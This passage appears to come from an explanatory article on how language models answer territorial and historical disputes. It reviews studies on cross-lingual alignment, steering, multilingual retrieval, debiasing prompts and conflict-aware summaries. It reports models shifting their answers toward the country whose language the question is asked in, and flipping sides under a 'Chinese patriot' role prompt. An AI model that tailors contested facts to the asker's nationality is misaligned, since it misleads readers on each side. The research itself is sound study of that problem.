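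Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured that loss by applying four methods of bringing languages closer together to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Average accuracy on general knowledge rose by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but all four methods made the model worse, by up to 3.4 points, at questions with local answers, such as which emergency number to call. Han and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adjusting general and local knowledge in different layers of the model, but a trade-off remained.

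An answer about the islets contains some material that may vary by reader and some that should not. A Korean reader may reasonably expect the name Dokdo and a Japanese reader Takeshima, but both should learn about the 1877 order and the peace treaty. A developer would have to specify which parts may vary, because training that only rewards agreement between answers penalizes every difference.

Another approach, called steering, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) mapped several languages onto an English reference and then pushed two small models towards political neutrality. They report less left-right lean with little loss of quality. Their method pushes hardest when the model is most confident, which could backfire on questions about a war. Strong evidence may make a model confident that Russian soldiers took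 control of Crimea, and pushing that answer towards the middle would make it worse.

### Searching in several languages

Retrieval can supply accounts that the training text lacks. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested whether retrieval also makes answers more consistent. Their benchmark, BordIRlines, reuses the BorderLines questions and adds ten Wikipedia passages to each. In one setting, the passages were all in the language of the question, while in another, the system could choose from passages in English and all the claimants' languages.

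Retrieving passages in several languages helped more than retrieving them only in the question's language. Command-R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, gave matching answers across languages 64.2% of the time without retrieval, 74.3% with passages in the question's language and 78.7% with passages in several languages. For GPT-4o, passages in the question's language alone lowered consistency from 79.9% to 77.2%. Passages in several languages also nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's tendency to favour the country in control when asked in that country's language, cutting the measured gap from 23.6 to 0.9.

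The models largely followed the passages they were given. When those passages were in a different language from the question, the lean reversed. Answers were most consistent when the models were given only English passages, which is another form of the English anchor.

A model can search several languages and still read passages mostly in one. When the question was in English, 94% of the passages the system picked were also in English, although it could have picked others. English speakers, who already hear least about other countries' claimants, would gain least from multilingual search unless the developer reserved some of the selection for passages in other languages.

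Answers can also differ when the source is the same. For the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, the system retrieved the same neutral English passage for questions in every language. GPT-4o still cited Vietnam's legal framework and named Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, and cited Chinese administration and named China when asked in Chinese.

Wikipedia is an easy test because all its editions share a neutrality policy. In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with state media instead, using four models, including GPT-4o. They compared searching only outlets from the country linked to the question's language with searching all claimants' outlets together. Pooling the outlets made every model answer more consistently across languages and favour the country in control less. But the pooled results also agreed least with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard for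 factual accuracy.

That standard is debatable for a question of ownership, and it favours Wikipedia passages by design. Still, the result suggests that a model can give everyone the same answer and be further from the best available account. Most of the material in such a pool comes from parties with an interest in the outcome.

The largest splits came from state outlets' English articles, which governments aim at foreign readers. When they read only one country's English outlets, Llama and Command-R named the country in control more than twice as often in that country's language as in the other claimants' languages. The outlets' articles in their own languages had a weaker effect. An assistant that looks for a foreign perspective but reads only English may therefore find the version the government wrote for foreign readers.

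Governments also publish very different amounts. Li and colleagues' collection has 215,984 English articles from government-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. A search that ranked these articles together would probably return far more Russian pages about Crimea. Wider search has a similar drawback outside the laboratory, since searches in Russian already return many more state outlets than searches in English. Limiting the number of pages from each government would help, as would reserving places for courts, aid organisations and independent reporters.

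A model can also compare the documents it retrieves before it answers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had GPT-4o do this for territorial disputes, and its scores on two measures of agreement rose by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary retrieval. But both measures counted an answer as correct when it named the country in control, so a model that always sided with an occupying power would have scored perfectly.

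### Asking the model to be unbiased

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Salnikov and colleagues tested this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* on 109 disputed events from 55 conflicts. Each event involved two of four powers, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The researchers wrote a neutral description of each event and an account from each side. For the First Opium War, the British account stresses free trade, and the Chinese one stresses public health and sovereignty.

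Four models then chose which account was correct. They could also answer that both were equally correct, or that both were wrong or misleading. The researchers ran every question three times under each of five conditions:

- **Baseline:** the two accounts, without naming the countries behind them.
- **Debiasing:** the same, plus a request for an answer that was "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes".
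- **Countries named:** a label stating whose position each account was.
- **Labels swapped:** the American account labelled as Chinese, for example, and the Chinese one as American.
- **Chinese patriot:** an instruction to answer as a Chinese patriot, from the Chinese perspective.

The table gives the results for disputes between the United States and China. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers in which the model chose the American account, and the second is the percentage in which it chose the Chinese one. In the remaining answers, the model treated the two accounts alike.

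| Model | Developer country | Baseline | Debiasing | Countries named | Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81–19 | 83–17 | 71–21 | 5–95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29–24 | 24–21 | 38–14 | 0–93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31–21 | 36–17 | 24–14 | 0–93 |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71–14 | 67–14 | 14–24 | 0–100 |

At baseline, all four models chose the American account more often than the Chinese one. GigaChat, the Russian model, also chose the American account more often than the Soviet one, 64% to 28%. Asking for an unbiased answer changed little. GPT-4o-mini's rise from 81% to 83% is a difference of one answer out of 42.

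Naming the countries had a larger but less predictable effect. GigaChat called both accounts equally correct 62% of the time, up from 14%. But in disputes between Britain and the United States, naming the countries strengthened GPT-4o-mini's preference for the American side, to 91%.

When the researchers swapped the labels, the models often rejected both accounts. Llama's rejection rate rose from 5% at baseline to 76%, and Qwen's rose from 10% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the swap confused the models. The mismatch between argument and country may have caused the rejections, which would mean that the models respond to the content as well as to the name.

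Salnikov and colleagues also ran the test in Chinese, Russian and French and judged the differences marginal. The difference seems more than marginal for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the American account over the Chinese one about 80% of the time in English and 57% in Chinese. But it could be due to chance, because the test included only 14 events for that pair of countries.

A model can prefer one account in this test without being biased, and "both equally correct" isn't always the fair answer. Many of the paired accounts make compatible points. For example, Britain could have wanted trade while China wanted to protect its people's health. The researchers acknowledge that covering only four major powers left out the Global South. Language models drafted some of the accounts, which the researchers then reviewed and edited.

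A vague request for fairness barely changed the answers, but assigning the role of a Chinese patriot reversed them. The role also affected answers about disputes that did not involve China. In that role, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Soviet one 40% of the time, down from 76%.

### Telling the model how to handle a disagreement

Specific instructions can also help. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles about a night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When told only to summarise them, the model often picked one side's version, and a model judge scored its neutrality at 0.47 out of 1. The score was 1.00 when the model was told to preserve the conflict, attribute each claim and leave the dispute unresolved, and 0.95 when it was asked for a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides. The exact wording may therefore matter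 less than telling the model that a disagreement exists.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined neutrality as reporting the disagreement and saying who holds each view, which is what the winning prompt told the model to do. They also tested only one event, and they warn that the same instruction could create false balance when one account is clearly untrue. A model that followed it on Bucha would have to leave open whether Russian soldiers had killed civilians.

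*AutoJourn* (2026), an automated journalism system, writes one summary that agrees with a position and one that disagrees, then merges them under an instruction that emphasises equal representation. This approach carries the same risk of false balance.

A more selective prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs the model to build the summary on facts that the articles share. When sources conflict on an important fact, such as a death toll, the model should give both versions with brief attribution, not silently adopt the one that most sources repeat. This would keep most of the answer plain and attribute only the disputed parts. But ten articles from one country can share an error or an omission, so the prompt works better after a search has found sources from several countries.

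### What the answer can show its reader

Attribution makes answers longer. "The 1951 treaty does not name the islets" is eight words. The sentence grows to 29 words if it adds that Japan takes this as support for its claim and that South Korea replies that the three islands the treaty does name are only examples. A 120-word answer has room for about 15 statements of the first length or four of the second. An assistant should keep full attribution and replies for the claims central to the dispute, and state agreed facts briefly.

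Labels for state media are shorter, but a single label can mislead. The database Li and colleagues used puts Al Jazeera, Voice of America and Russian state television in its most controlled category, though it moved Voice of America's parent agency there only in 2025. "Funded by Qatar's government" is more informative than "state media" and easier to check.

Labels may also affect the model. In Salnikov and colleagues' test, naming the countries changed the models' choices, sometimes shifting them towards treating unequal accounts as equal. A developer could have separate software add the labels after the model has written its answer, but the model would then lack information it might need to judge a source, so the developer would have to test both arrangements.

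An assistant could also state which languages it searched, but that alone might falsely reassure readers, since a search in Japanese, Korean and English can still return almost entirely English pages. A count of the pages it used, such as "seven English, two Japanese, one Korean", takes one line and would reveal the imbalance, but it wouldn't show whether the Korean page affected the answer.

Finally, an assistant could offer each side's full case behind a link or a button. This keeps the first answer short, and the patriot test suggests that models readily produce arguments from a national perspective when prompted. But few people would probably open both cases, so the first answer would still need the strongest points from each side.
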